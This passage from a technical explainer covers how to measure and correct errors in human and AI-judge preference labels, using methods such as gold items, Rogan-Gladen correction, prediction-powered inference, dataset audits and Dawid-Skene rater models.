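| 55% | 33 |
| 65% | 70 |
| 75% | about 250 |

If the longer response is worse in a fifth of all pairs, a random set of 50 gold items will contain only about ten such pairs. An accuracy of 65% on ten items has a margin of error of about 30 points. A team that suspects a particular bias should therefore choose gold items that test for it. The team can also divide these items among many raters, which shows whether the group has the bias on average but not which raters have it.

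### Correcting a win rate for known errors

Once a project knows a rater's error rates, it can correct totals that depend on the rater's labels. Suppose a developer compares chatbots A and B on many prompts. Let θ be A's true win rate, the share of prompts on which its response is better. The rater picks A with probability q_A when A is better, and picks B with probability q_B when B is better. A's observed win rate w combines its correctly recorded wins with B's wins that the rater gives to A:

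w = θ × q_A + (1 − θ) × (1 − q_B)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and originally corrected disease rates for errors in screening tests:

θ = (w + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

If A wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, q_A is 0.9 and q_B is 0.7, then θ = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5. The chatbots are equally good, and A's apparent lead comes from the rater's errors.

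Rearranging the first equation shows two different effects of error:

w − ½ = (q_A + q_B − 1) × (θ − ½) + (q_A − q_B) / 2

The first term shrinks the true lead. If a rater is right 80% of the time whichever chatbot is better, a true win rate of 70% appears as 62%. The second term moves the result toward one chatbot and can change the apparent winner. The first effect corresponds only roughly to noise, and the second only roughly to bias. A length bias shrinks the lead without favoring either chatbot if both are equally likely to write the longer response. Noise alone can make q_A larger than q_B if A tends to win by wide margins and lose narrowly.

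Some judges' errors favor one side enough to hide which system people prefer. In *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, as a judge of stories and summaries. With one prompt, its average accuracy was 80.2% when people preferred the first system's text and 42.8% when they preferred the second's. If those rates held for a single pair of systems, the judge would pick the first system about 57% of the time even if people never preferred it, and about 80% of the time if they always did.

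The correction makes the win rate less precise, because dividing by q_A + q_B − 1 magnifies sampling error. In the 60% example, suppose the recorded win rate comes from 1,000 comparisons and the error rates come from 100 gold items of each kind. The raw figure has a margin of error of about 3 points but is centered on the wrong value. The corrected figure of 50% has a margin of about 10 points.

The formula also corrects only the total. It can show that many of A's recorded wins are false but not which ones, so it doesn't correct the individual labels used to train a reward model.

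### Correcting AI judges with a small human sample

AI judges are cheap enough to label thousands of pairs, and people can label a few hundred of the same kind to measure the judge's errors. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. They used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the error rates of their judge, GPT-4.1 mini. The correction reduced bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, but the confidence intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 points.

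Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating error rates and measures the judge's average error directly:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the large sample + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small sample

A label counts as 1 if it favors A and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge prefers A in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On 200 human-labeled pairs, the judge chooses A 61% of the time and people choose it 52% of the time, a difference of 9 percentage points. The corrected win rate is therefore 60 − 9 = 51%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its labels are poor predictors of the human ones. In simulations, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this approach and a closely related one had less bias and more efficient confidence intervals than the Rogan-Gladen formula.

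Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labeled sample that represents the large one. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen still works when A wins more often in one sample than in the other, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. That condition often fails for biases that depend on style. A judge that favors long answers will make different errors about a wordy chatbot than about a terse one, so error rates measured on one don't apply to the other.

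*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of this failure. Mistral Large judged whether two models' biology answers were correct, and was much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's. The model it misjudged more often was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put it ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an extension that lets error rates differ between kinds of output, which helps only if the project has identified the kinds that matter.

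### The limit on savings from an AI judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many trusted labels such corrections can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the trusted ones. Even with unlimited judge labels, no unbiased method that uses a random sample of trusted labels can reduce the number it needs by more than a fraction ρ². They then showed that ρ² is at most one half whenever

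0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the trusted labels ≤ evaluated model's score

On a two-answer test, the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is its accuracy, and the model's score is the model's accuracy. So when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, a project that would need 1,000 trusted labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it. A useless judge that marks every answer correct helps show why. If the model scores 90%, this judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, so a real judge with 90% agreement may add little information.

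In head-to-head comparisons, the model's score is its win rate, so the theorem applies when the judge's agreement with experts is no higher than that win rate. It usually doesn't cover evenly matched models, but the savings there are often small too. If two models are equally good and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ = 2 × agreement − 1. A judge with 70% agreement then saves 16% of the trusted labels, and one with 80% saves 36%. Saving half the labels requires about 85% agreement. The best GPT-4 prompt Dubois and colleagues tested for AlpacaFarm matched the majority of three crowdworkers 68% of the time, which would save about 13%.

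The evidence from real comparisons is similar. Dorner and colleagues found that using GPT-4 as a judge would always save less than half of the expert labels on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, though it came close to half for some models. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues evaluated on Chatbot Arena data did better with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, than the same human labels did alone.

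A judge can save more trusted labels when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum saving rises from half of the trusted labels to three quarters. The theorem also applies to crowdworkers when experts supply the trusted labels, because it doesn't assume the judge is an AI model.

### Where gold items mislead

Project teams prefer gold items with obvious answers, and raters do better on those than on ordinary pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater's accuracy falls from 95% at a three-point quality gap to 73% at a one-point gap. Using the 95% figure to correct labels on the one-point pairs would give an estimated win rate of 60% when the true rate is 70%.

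Harder gold items bring a different problem, because careful raters also disagree about them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges some pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Suppose that on every pair a careful rater and the expert each have an 80% chance of choosing the more popular response. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs agrees 64% of the time. Telling these two raters apart reliably takes about 1,000 checks. If the chance is 98% instead, the agreement rates are 96% and 87%, and about 60 checks are enough. Easy gold items are therefore good for catching inattention, but they are a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

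For three real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. They recommend asking raters to label some pairs twice instead. This doesn't depend on the expert's tastes but, like any retest, it can't reveal a stable bias.

Raters may also recognize the gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that when the pool of gold items is small, the items repeat and workers identify them. Workers can also share the answers. A rater who takes care only over familiar gold items will look accurate while guessing on everything else.

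Gold items can reveal a bias only if the people who wrote the answers don't share it. If they do share it, their wrong answers lower the scores of accurate raters. Suppose researchers who favor length chose the longer, worse response on 10% of their gold items. A rater who is always right scores 90%, while a rater who also favors length and makes the same mistakes and no others scores 100%.

### Screening raters by agreement with researchers

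Many projects use gold items to decide whom to hire. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a test of 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who matched the reference answers more than 70% of the time. The paper's five student authors supplied those answers and chose questions on which most of them agreed.

A test of this length removes nearly all people who click at random, since only about 2% of them would get the 18 matches needed to pass. It is less reliable for everyone else. About 27% of people whose true agreement with the researchers is 75% would fail, and about 15% of those whose true agreement is 60% would pass.

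The test also selects for the researchers' tastes. Suppose half the applicants prefer detailed answers, as the researchers do, and agree with them 80% of the time, while the other half prefer brief answers and agree 60% of the time. About 89% of the first group and 15% of the second would pass, so people who prefer detail would make up about 85% of those hired. The hired raters would agree with one another more often, which could look like less noise, and more gold items from the same researchers wouldn't reveal the shift.

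We don't know whether this happened in AlpacaFarm. The crowdworkers who passed did favor longer responses, but the paper doesn't compare their preferences with those of the 18 rejected applicants. A project could check by having some rejected applicants label the same pairs as the people it hired. Readers can at least judge the risk if researchers report how they chose their gold items, how often the items appeared and what score raters needed. The checklist in *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) includes all three.

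## Expert audits of crowdsourced preference labels

An audit checks labels that are already in the dataset, whereas gold items test raters on pairs that the project team chose. The team asks people it trusts more than the original raters to relabel some of the dataset's pairs, then counts how often the new labels differ from the old ones. A difference can mean that the original label was wrong, that neither response was better, or that the auditors judged by another standard.

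### The steps of an audit

1. Draw a sample of pairs, preferably at random, so that the results describe the whole dataset.
2. Have the auditors label the pairs blind, with the original labels hidden and the responses in shuffled order.
3. Settle the pairs on which the auditors disagree.
4. Compare the auditors' verdicts with the original labels.
5. Assign a cause to each mismatch, such as an overlooked factual error or an ambiguous question.

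In *PairPref*, two annotators blindly relabeled 200 pairs of situations in which a chatbot should or shouldn't use a remembered preference. They saw the options in shuffled order, without the original labels or AI models' verdicts, and could answer "uncertain". Both annotators confirmed the original labels on 180 pairs and reversed them on 16. All 16 were among the 107 pairs whose text the researchers had just revised, so the revisions are a more likely cause than careless labeling. *PairPref* recommends reviewing such pairs rather than flipping their labels automatically.

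Auditors can settle disagreements by discussion (adjudication) or by majority vote. Discussion corrects slips, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the others. A majority vote keeps the judgments independent, but it counts a 2–1 split as much as a unanimous verdict. Reporting the votes from before any discussion, as *PairPref* does, lets readers see how strongly the auditors agreed.

Outside evidence can also settle a dispute. In *SALUS* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, two PhD students agreed on 86% of 298 tasks before adjudication. They then compared their verdicts with other groups' error reports and re-examined every conflict. They found 166 faulty tasks and attributed only 14 of them to an ambiguous question. Preference audits seldom have such evidence, and ambiguity affects their results much more.

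### Samples chosen because the labels looked wrong

If most labels are correct, auditors who check a random sample spend most of their time on correct ones. In the first version of *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, from October 2024, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) used eight existing reward models to screen the labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses (HH). None of the eight scored the crowdworker's chosen response higher on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three did on another 18.7%. The researchers then drew 40 pairs from each of four groups, ranging from pairs where no model favored the chosen response to pairs where all eight did.

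Three members of their lab, all familiar with HH, relabeled the 160 pairs. They could also mark both responses as good or both as bad, and a majority vote decided each verdict. They preferred the response the crowdworker had rejected on 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad on another 25%.

The first 25% is not an error rate for HH, because the pairs with no support from the models make up a quarter of the sample but only 7.1% of the dataset. A proper estimate weights each group by its size:

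dataset rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the dataset × rate within the group)

Suppose the auditors preferred the rejected response on 60% of the pairs with no support, 30% of those with low support and 5% of the rest. The average over the sample would be 25%, but the estimate for the dataset would be about 14%.

The 2025 version describes the 160 pairs as a random sample, with 80 from the helpful part of HH and 80 from the harmless part. A reader could easily take the 25% as an estimate for the whole dataset. Even then, it would need reweighting because the harmless part makes up only about 27% of HH.

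The first version also gives a figure of 64% for human mistakes in a still narrower group, the pairs on which all eight reward models and a majority of the auditors favored the rejected response. There are at most 40 such pairs, so the margin of error is at least 15 percentage points either way. If 64% of all the pairs without model support were mistakes, those mistakes would make up about 4.5% of HH. Elsewhere, the same version describes the 64% as a different quantity, the share of all human mistakes that fall in the no-support group.

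The coding also raises doubts. Yeh and colleagues counted a pair as a human mistake if an auditor had noted an error in the original label, which suggests that the auditors could see that label. They also counted pairs without auditors' notes, reasoning that the mistake was usually obvious.

Yeh and colleagues' main example of a mistake is also open to question. A user who has been discussing dates says that board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The crowdworker chose a reply about board games over one that suggested other activities. Yeh and colleagues call this a clear error, and their discussion quotes the user as asking for "other activities." But the original wording could equally mean other board games, so the crowdworker may have read the question differently.

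*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* has a similar problem with a selected sample. Its researchers had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, focusing on ones where their trained in-house annotators had disagreed with outside annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the in-house group on 64% of the pairs and with the outside group on 44%. The main text compares the 64% with the 70% agreement between the two human groups and concludes that AI labels are further from expert judgment. But the 70% comes from a general set of 209 pairs, where GPT-4 might have agreed with the in-house group more often than it did on the disputed pairs.

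### Wrong labels, bad choices and disputed criteria

Pairs with two bad responses are a different problem from wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues classed 39% of these pairs as bad because both responses made harmful suggestions, and 36% because both contained misinformation or were irrelevant. The crowdworkers had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick a winner. Many of these pairs are probably near-ties, on which a second crowdworker could easily have chosen differently without either worker being wrong.

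The researchers also examined why their own auditors, whose overall agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.46), disagreed. They attributed 28% of the disagreement to subjective questions or missing context, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. In one example, a user thanks the chatbot for a pizza recipe. One reply offers help with other dishes, and the other only wishes the user a good meal. The choice depends on whether a rater values engagement or brevity, which the instructions didn't specify.

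Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues examined the harmless part of HH on a larger scale in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). For this part, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and then marked which of two replies was more harmful, without being given a definition of harm. The researchers read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then used it to sort about 4,200 replies, a random tenth of those the crowdworkers had judged less harmful.

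| Reply that the crowdworker judged less harmful | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

These figures are not error rates either, because Chehbouni and colleagues deliberately accepted the crowdworkers' own interpretations of harm and did not relabel the pairs. A crowdworker who preferred a row of punctuation marks to an insult was following the instructions, which said to consider only harm. For a developer who wants a chatbot that refuses politely, the problem is the criterion and the responses on offer, and more labels of the same kind would not fix it.

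The harmful replies are harder to interpret. Chehbouni and colleagues say that crowdworkers chose them only because the alternatives were worse, and Yeh and colleagues found many pairs in which both replies were harmful. But the categories describe only the chosen reply, so they can't show whether the alternative was worse or the crowdworker passed over a harmless one by mistake.

Crowdworkers could also easily have reversed their labels by confusing the two tasks, since they had to mark the worse reply here and the better reply in the helpful part. A single lapse would be random noise, but a worker who misunderstood the task throughout would introduce systematic bias. Relabeling both replies would show how many labels were reversed, and grouping those labels by worker would help distinguish noise from bias.

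### HH-Clean

Yeh and colleagues used their audit to build a corrected dataset, HH-Clean, with a different treatment for each suspected cause:

- They flipped every label that none of the eight reward models supported, because human mistakes seemed concentrated there.
- They removed the pairs with low support in the harmless part, where the auditors had often called both responses bad.
- They kept the other pairs, including those that seemed to reflect differences in taste.

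They then trained one chatbot on HH-Clean and another on the original data. On 100 prompts judged by GPT-4o, the HH-Clean chatbot won or tied 77% of the time. Because this figure includes ties, it overstates how often the cleaning produced a better response. The model trained on HH-Clean also predicted 83% of the preferences in its test set, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original data. But each model had its own test set, and labels that reward models have already corrected should be easier for another model to predict.

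The audit doesn't support flipping every label in a group. Even among the pairs where the auditors agreed with the reward models, they attributed only 64% to human mistakes. If the eight models share a bias, such as favoring long answers, flipping the labels they disagree with adds that bias to the data. Having people recheck the pairs first would reduce this risk, and Yeh and colleagues suggest such rechecks for future data collection.

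### Crowdworkers against experts

The comparison of 209 pairs was between in-house annotators, who were highly educated and had been through several rounds of training, and outside annotators from the general public. When an audit finds a mismatch, one annotator may simply have noticed a difference that the other missed. Most disagreements in this comparison were of that kind, and the two groups made opposite choices on only 4.5% of pairs.

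Setting aside "same quality" verdicts, the paper reports 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite choices. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs that one group still rated "same." When both groups picked a winner, they therefore picked the same one about 92% of the time. The outside annotators probably made few clear mistakes, unless both groups made the same ones. The researchers did not adjudicate the disagreements, so we don't know which group was right in those cases.

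MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair, allows a more informative comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the labels come from crowdworkers and two from experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field). *ResponseRank* combines the four by majority vote, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of raters who preferred each response. Both methods give expert and crowdworker labels equal weight.

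Keeping the labels separate would give three agreement rates: among crowdworkers (A_cc), among experts (A_ee) and between the two groups (A_ce). Suppose both groups lean the same way on every pair and the experts are just more consistent. Then, leaving ties aside,

2A_ce − 1 = √((2A_cc − 1) × (2A_ee − 1))

If crowdworkers agree with one another 68% of the time and experts 80%, the two groups should agree with each other 73% of the time. A measured rate of 65% would suggest that they tend to prefer different responses on some pairs, or at least that the experts' advantage is concentrated on certain kinds of pairs. This comparison can't show which group is right or detect a bias that both groups share.

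Published agreement rates for MultiPref mostly cover all four raters together. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. This figure combines agreement among crowdworkers, among experts, and between the two groups, so it can't show whether the crowdworkers differ systematically from the experts.

The early OpenAI summarization project reported all three agreement rates. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the formula predicts 72.5% agreement between the two groups. The measured rate in the test with overlapping labels was 72%, which fits the earlier conclusion that the labelers' errors were largely noise.

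### High agreement in datasets labeled by specialists

Some newer projects hire specialists from the start. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Science annotators had relevant degrees, code annotators had worked as software engineers, and annotators of non-English text were fluent in the language they labeled. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, far above the 0.268 for MultiPref.

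Much of this agreement comes from how the researchers processed the labels. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. They then calculated kappa from the remaining ratings.

This filter produces high agreement even from random ratings. With three annotators, 60 of the 216 possible combinations of ratings pass. If every combination were equally likely, those 60 would have a weighted kappa of 0.83. With five annotators, at least three must favor the same response, and those three are never more than two points apart, so every pair passes. Random ratings would then give a kappa of about 0.88.

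The HelpSteer3 labels are clearly not random, because reward models trained on them did well on separate tests. But we can infer almost nothing from a kappa of 0.89 about how often the specialists originally agreed. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for the high figure. Kappa was also almost the same for general questions (0.896), for which annotators needed no special qualifications, as for science (0.894) and code (0.897).

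The predecessor dataset shows a similar gap. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness scores. By then, reviewers had checked every annotation at least twice, and the project had removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest scores. Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded labels and obtained 0.389. Their figure is lower partly because they measured agreement on the difference between two scores instead of on each score.

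Filtering labels by rater agreement removes careless errors, but it also removes minority tastes and correct answers that most raters missed. The remaining labels contain little evidence of how common each was. Releasing the individual labels, as Zhang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2, lets researchers study all three.

### Why one audit pass can't tell a slip from a habit

Suppose an auditor correctly overturns a label because the winning response contained invented references. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a similar case in HelpSteer2, where a response with five unverifiable citations received the top helpfulness score. The rater may have forgotten to check the citations, or may never check citations at all. Both explanations fit the original score and the auditor's verdict equally well.

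Coding the cause of an error doesn't separate noise from bias, because the code describes what was wrong with the response, not why the rater missed it. Raters' own explanations don't solve the problem either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the short justifications that annotators wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness, and the paper takes this as a sign that instructions to focus on substance worked. But annotators who know that style shouldn't count have a reason not to mention it, and they may not notice its influence on their choices.

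Experiments can reveal influences that raters don't report. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used language models to write responses that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. An auditor looking at one of those labels would see only a missed error. Researchers can detect the skew by comparing many labels across levels of assertiveness.

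An audit can separate slips from shared habits if it adds a third label. After the experts have overturned a set of labels, new crowdworkers from the original pool label the same pairs. Suppose crowdworkers slip 18.4% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and the experts are right. If the original errors were all slips, the new crowdworkers would side with the experts on about 82 of every 100 overturned labels. If the errors all came from a habit that the whole pool shares, they would do so on only about 18. A result of 60 would suggest that about a third of the errors came from a shared habit:

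(82 − 60) / (82 − 18) ≈ 0.34

The estimate is rough. Random errors are more common on hard pairs, and the overturned labels will include many of those, which makes noise look like bias. The new crowdworkers also won't reproduce a bias peculiar to one original rater, so detecting that bias requires asking the same rater again. MultiPref already contains the labels for a version of the test with new crowdworkers. When both experts prefer one response and one crowdworker prefers the other, the second crowdworker's label shows whether the error tends to repeat.

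Neither the HH audits nor the comparison of 209 pairs included this extra step, so their results only loosely limit how common each kind of error could be. In Yeh and colleagues' sample, slips and habits together can account for most of the 25% of labels that the auditors reversed, but the share due to each is unknown. The opposite choices in 4.5% of the 209 pairs are a similar mixture.

### When the experts disagree

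Disagreement among experts limits how small an error rate an audit can detect. If two equally accurate experts make independent errors and agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. One of them auditing a perfect dataset would mark about 16% of its labels as wrong. A majority of three would still mark about 7% as wrong.

The Rogan-Gladen correction for win rates also works for audits. If auditors reject a fraction f_w of the correct labels, accept a fraction f_c of the wrong ones and report a share p_obs as wrong, the true share is

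p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

If 10% of labels are wrong and auditors misjudge 10% of both the right and the wrong labels, the audit will show an 18% error rate, and half of the labels it marks as wrong will be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human checks of AI answers and notes that a larger sample doesn't remove the distortion.

Auditors can also be tested on gold items. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image labels, an annotator judged 30 control images with known true labels. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an audit that found 20% of labels wrong would imply a true figure of 28%. However, the reported percentages imply that only about 15 of the controls had correct labels, and an annotator who wrongly rejects 10% of correct labels would still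 have about a one in five chance of accepting all 15.

Better tools can make auditors more accurate. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. They trained a reward model on each set and measured each model's average score on several benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
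|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| The full procedure, with web search and AI assistants | 3.2 points |

Before the checks, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from rereading alone may be due to chance. The larger gain with tools suggests that rereading often misses errors that fact-checking or running code would catch. But because the auditors had access to AI assistants, some of the assistants' biases may have entered the corrected labels.

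Tools and training help less when the disagreement is about taste. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had four people check 100 pairs of grammar corrections that AI judges had labeled. The four reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous, but on only 38% of those where the judges split. When one correction rewrote the sentence and the other did not, the human consensus favored the rewrite 83.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the AI judges. An audit that used the human consensus as its reference would find the judges biased against rewrites, although a teacher who wanted students' sentences changed as little as possible would say the people were biased toward them.

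## Estimating each rater's error rates without known answers

If several raters label the same pairs, a project can estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of their agreements, without the trusted answers that gold items and audits require. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979 to handle conflicting records that different clinicians had made of the same patients. Most later methods are variations on it.

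### The Dawid-Skene model

The model assumes that every pair has one correct label, which nobody observes, and that each rater has a confusion matrix that stays the same from pair to pair. It also assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the correct label.

Let π_k be the share of pairs whose correct label is k, and let θ_j(k, l) be the chance that rater j gives label l when the correct label is k. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed labels, is

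likelihood = ∏ over pairs i of [ Σ over k of π_k × ∏ over raters j of θ_j(k, z_ij) ]

where z_ij is the label that rater j gave pair i. The goal is to find the shares and matrices that make the likelihood as large as possible. If we knew the correct labels, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the most probable labels. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the labels and alternates between the two calculations:

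- The M-step treats T_i(k), the current probability that label k is correct for pair i, as a fractional count. The new θ_j(k, l) is the sum of T_i(k) over the pairs that rater j labeled l, divided by the sum over all the pairs that rater j labeled. The new π_k is the average of T_i(k).
- The E-step updates the probabilities. T_i(k) is π_k × ∏ θ_j(k, z_ij), divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible labels.

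Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label five pairs. The share of votes for the left-hand response serves as the starting guess.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Starting chance that left is better | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | right | right | right | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | left | left | right | 67% | 87% |
| 4 | right | right | left | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | left | right | left | 67% | 73% |

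The starting chances add up to 2.67 pairs on which left is better. Ana chose left on pairs 1, 3 and 5, which contribute 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 2.33 of that total, so her estimated accuracy is 2.33 / 2.67 = 87.5% when left is better. The M-step repeats this calculation for every rater and both answers.

| Rater | Accuracy when left is better | Accuracy when right is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 87.5% | 71.4% |
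| Ben | 62.5% | 85.7% |
| Cleo | 75.0% | 57.1% |

The E-step then weighs the votes. On pair 3, the expression for "left" is 0.533 × 0.875 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.073, and for "right" it is 0.467 × 0.286 × 0.143 × 0.571 = 0.011. The chance that left is better is therefore 0.073 / 0.084, or 87%. Pair 5 also had a 2–1 vote for left, but its estimate is less certain because the second vote for left came from Cleo instead of Ben. Cleo chooses left on an estimated 43% of the pairs where right is better, compared with 14% for Ben, so Cleo's vote for left is weaker evidence.

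Five pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the rounds continue, the algorithm ends up treating Ana as always right. A solution in which Ben is always right has the same likelihood, and which one the algorithm reaches depends only on the starting vote on pair 5.

### Why three raters are enough

With two possible answers, and raters who are equally accurate whichever answer is correct, there is a direct formula. The agreement rate c₁₂ between raters 1 and 2 depends on their accuracies a₁ and a₂:

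2c₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, which is why the earlier calculation from 70% agreement had to assume that both were equally accurate. A third rater adds two equations and only one unknown. Multiplying the equations that involve rater 1 and dividing by the remaining one gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1) / (2c₂₃ − 1)

If all three agreement rates are 70%, the right-hand side is 0.4 and each rater's accuracy is 81.6%, as before. If the rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. With a third rater, the formula no longer assumes equal accuracy, but it still assumes independent errors. A project also still has to rule out the mirror-image solution, in which every rater is usually wrong.

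The estimates need a lot of overlap between raters. When all agreement rates are near 70%, each rater's estimated accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points with 100 shared pairs and 3.5 points with 1,000. Large preference datasets have far fewer labels per rater. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, raters averaged only about 20 to 30 labels each. Even if the correct answers were known, 25 labels would leave a margin of about 15 points.

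Rating scales make the shortage of data worse, because a five-point scale needs a confusion matrix with 25 cells for each rater. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined the ratings of five AI judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. On all 1,600 summaries, Dawid-Skene scores correlated at 0.555 with the human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a simple average. On samples of 50 summaries, the advantage almost disappeared (0.529 compared with 0.526). Two-way preference labels should need less data, since each rater's matrix has only two unknown numbers.

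### What changes for preference pairs

Medical answers such as "fit for surgery" and "unfit" have fixed meanings, while "left is better" and "right is better" only record where the preferred response appeared. If a project shuffles the responses, left is the correct answer half the time, and a rater's matrix shows only overall accuracy, which is the average of its two accuracies, and position bias, which is half the difference between them. The rater in the earlier gold-item example, with accuracies of 92% and 68%, has an overall accuracy of 80% and leans 12 points toward the left. If the project records which response won and ignores where it appeared, the position effect averages out, leaving only overall accuracy.

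A preference for longer responses doesn't show up as a bias in this matrix. The longer response is on the left as often as on the right, so the preference lowers both accuracies. Relabeling the answers "longer is better" and "shorter is better" would expose the bias, but shuffling doesn't guarantee that the longer response is better half the time. The model would have to estimate how often it is better from the labels of the same raters who may favor length.

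Liu and colleagues point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the assumption of one correct label also fits preferences poorly. Where tastes differ, the Dawid-Skene model estimates the group's usual answer and counts consistent minority tastes as errors. A careful rater who likes brief answers can get the same low score as someone who guesses if the other raters tend to like detail.

### Adding difficulty, quality gaps and item features

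The basic model treats a near-tie and an obvious choice alike. GLAD, a model from 2009, gives each rater an ability α_j and each item an easiness β_i, which is always positive:

P(rater j is correct on item i) = σ(α_j × β_i)

In GLAD, a rater with ability 1 is right 82% of the time on a pair with easiness 1.5, but only 55% of the time when easiness is 0.2. Doubling the rater's ability raises these figures to 95% and 60%. Disagreement in GLAD can therefore come from a hard pair instead of a bad rater. The model cannot represent a pair on which a fake link fools most people, because it assumes that anyone with positive ability is right more than half the time on every pair.

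Crowd-BT, from 2013, adds a reliability η_j to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater j prefers A) = η_j × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_j) × σ(r_B − r_A)

A rater with η_j = 1 follows the scores, one with η_j = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η_j = 0 reverses them. Another approach, which *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses for AI judges, multiplies the score gap by a rater-specific number γ_j:

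P(rater j prefers A) = σ(γ_j × (r_A − r_B))

The two formulas describe different kinds of noise. A Crowd-BT rater with η_j = 0.9 errs at least 10% of the time however wide the gap is, as someone who misclicks would. A rater with γ_j = 0.5 is right 82% of the time at a gap of three points and 95% at six, as someone who has trouble seeing differences in quality would be. *Who can we trust?* (2026) applies the second idea to AI judges that report probabilities instead of choices. The ranking paper cautions that γ_j measures how well a judge fits the ranking the model has learned, not whether the judge is objectively correct. The same caution applies to any reliability estimate made without known answers.

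Separate scores for each response work best when the same few chatbots or texts appear in many comparisons. In training data, a response may appear in only one pair, so its score has to come from a model that takes the text as input. Raykar and colleagues (2010) introduced a method that does this by replacing the fixed share π_k with a classifier's prediction from the item's features. The E-step combines this prediction with the raters' labels, and the M-step retrains the classifier on the result. For preference labels, a reward model could serve as the classifier. The method can then use pairs with only one label, but the classifier learns whatever predicts the labels, including any taste the raters share.

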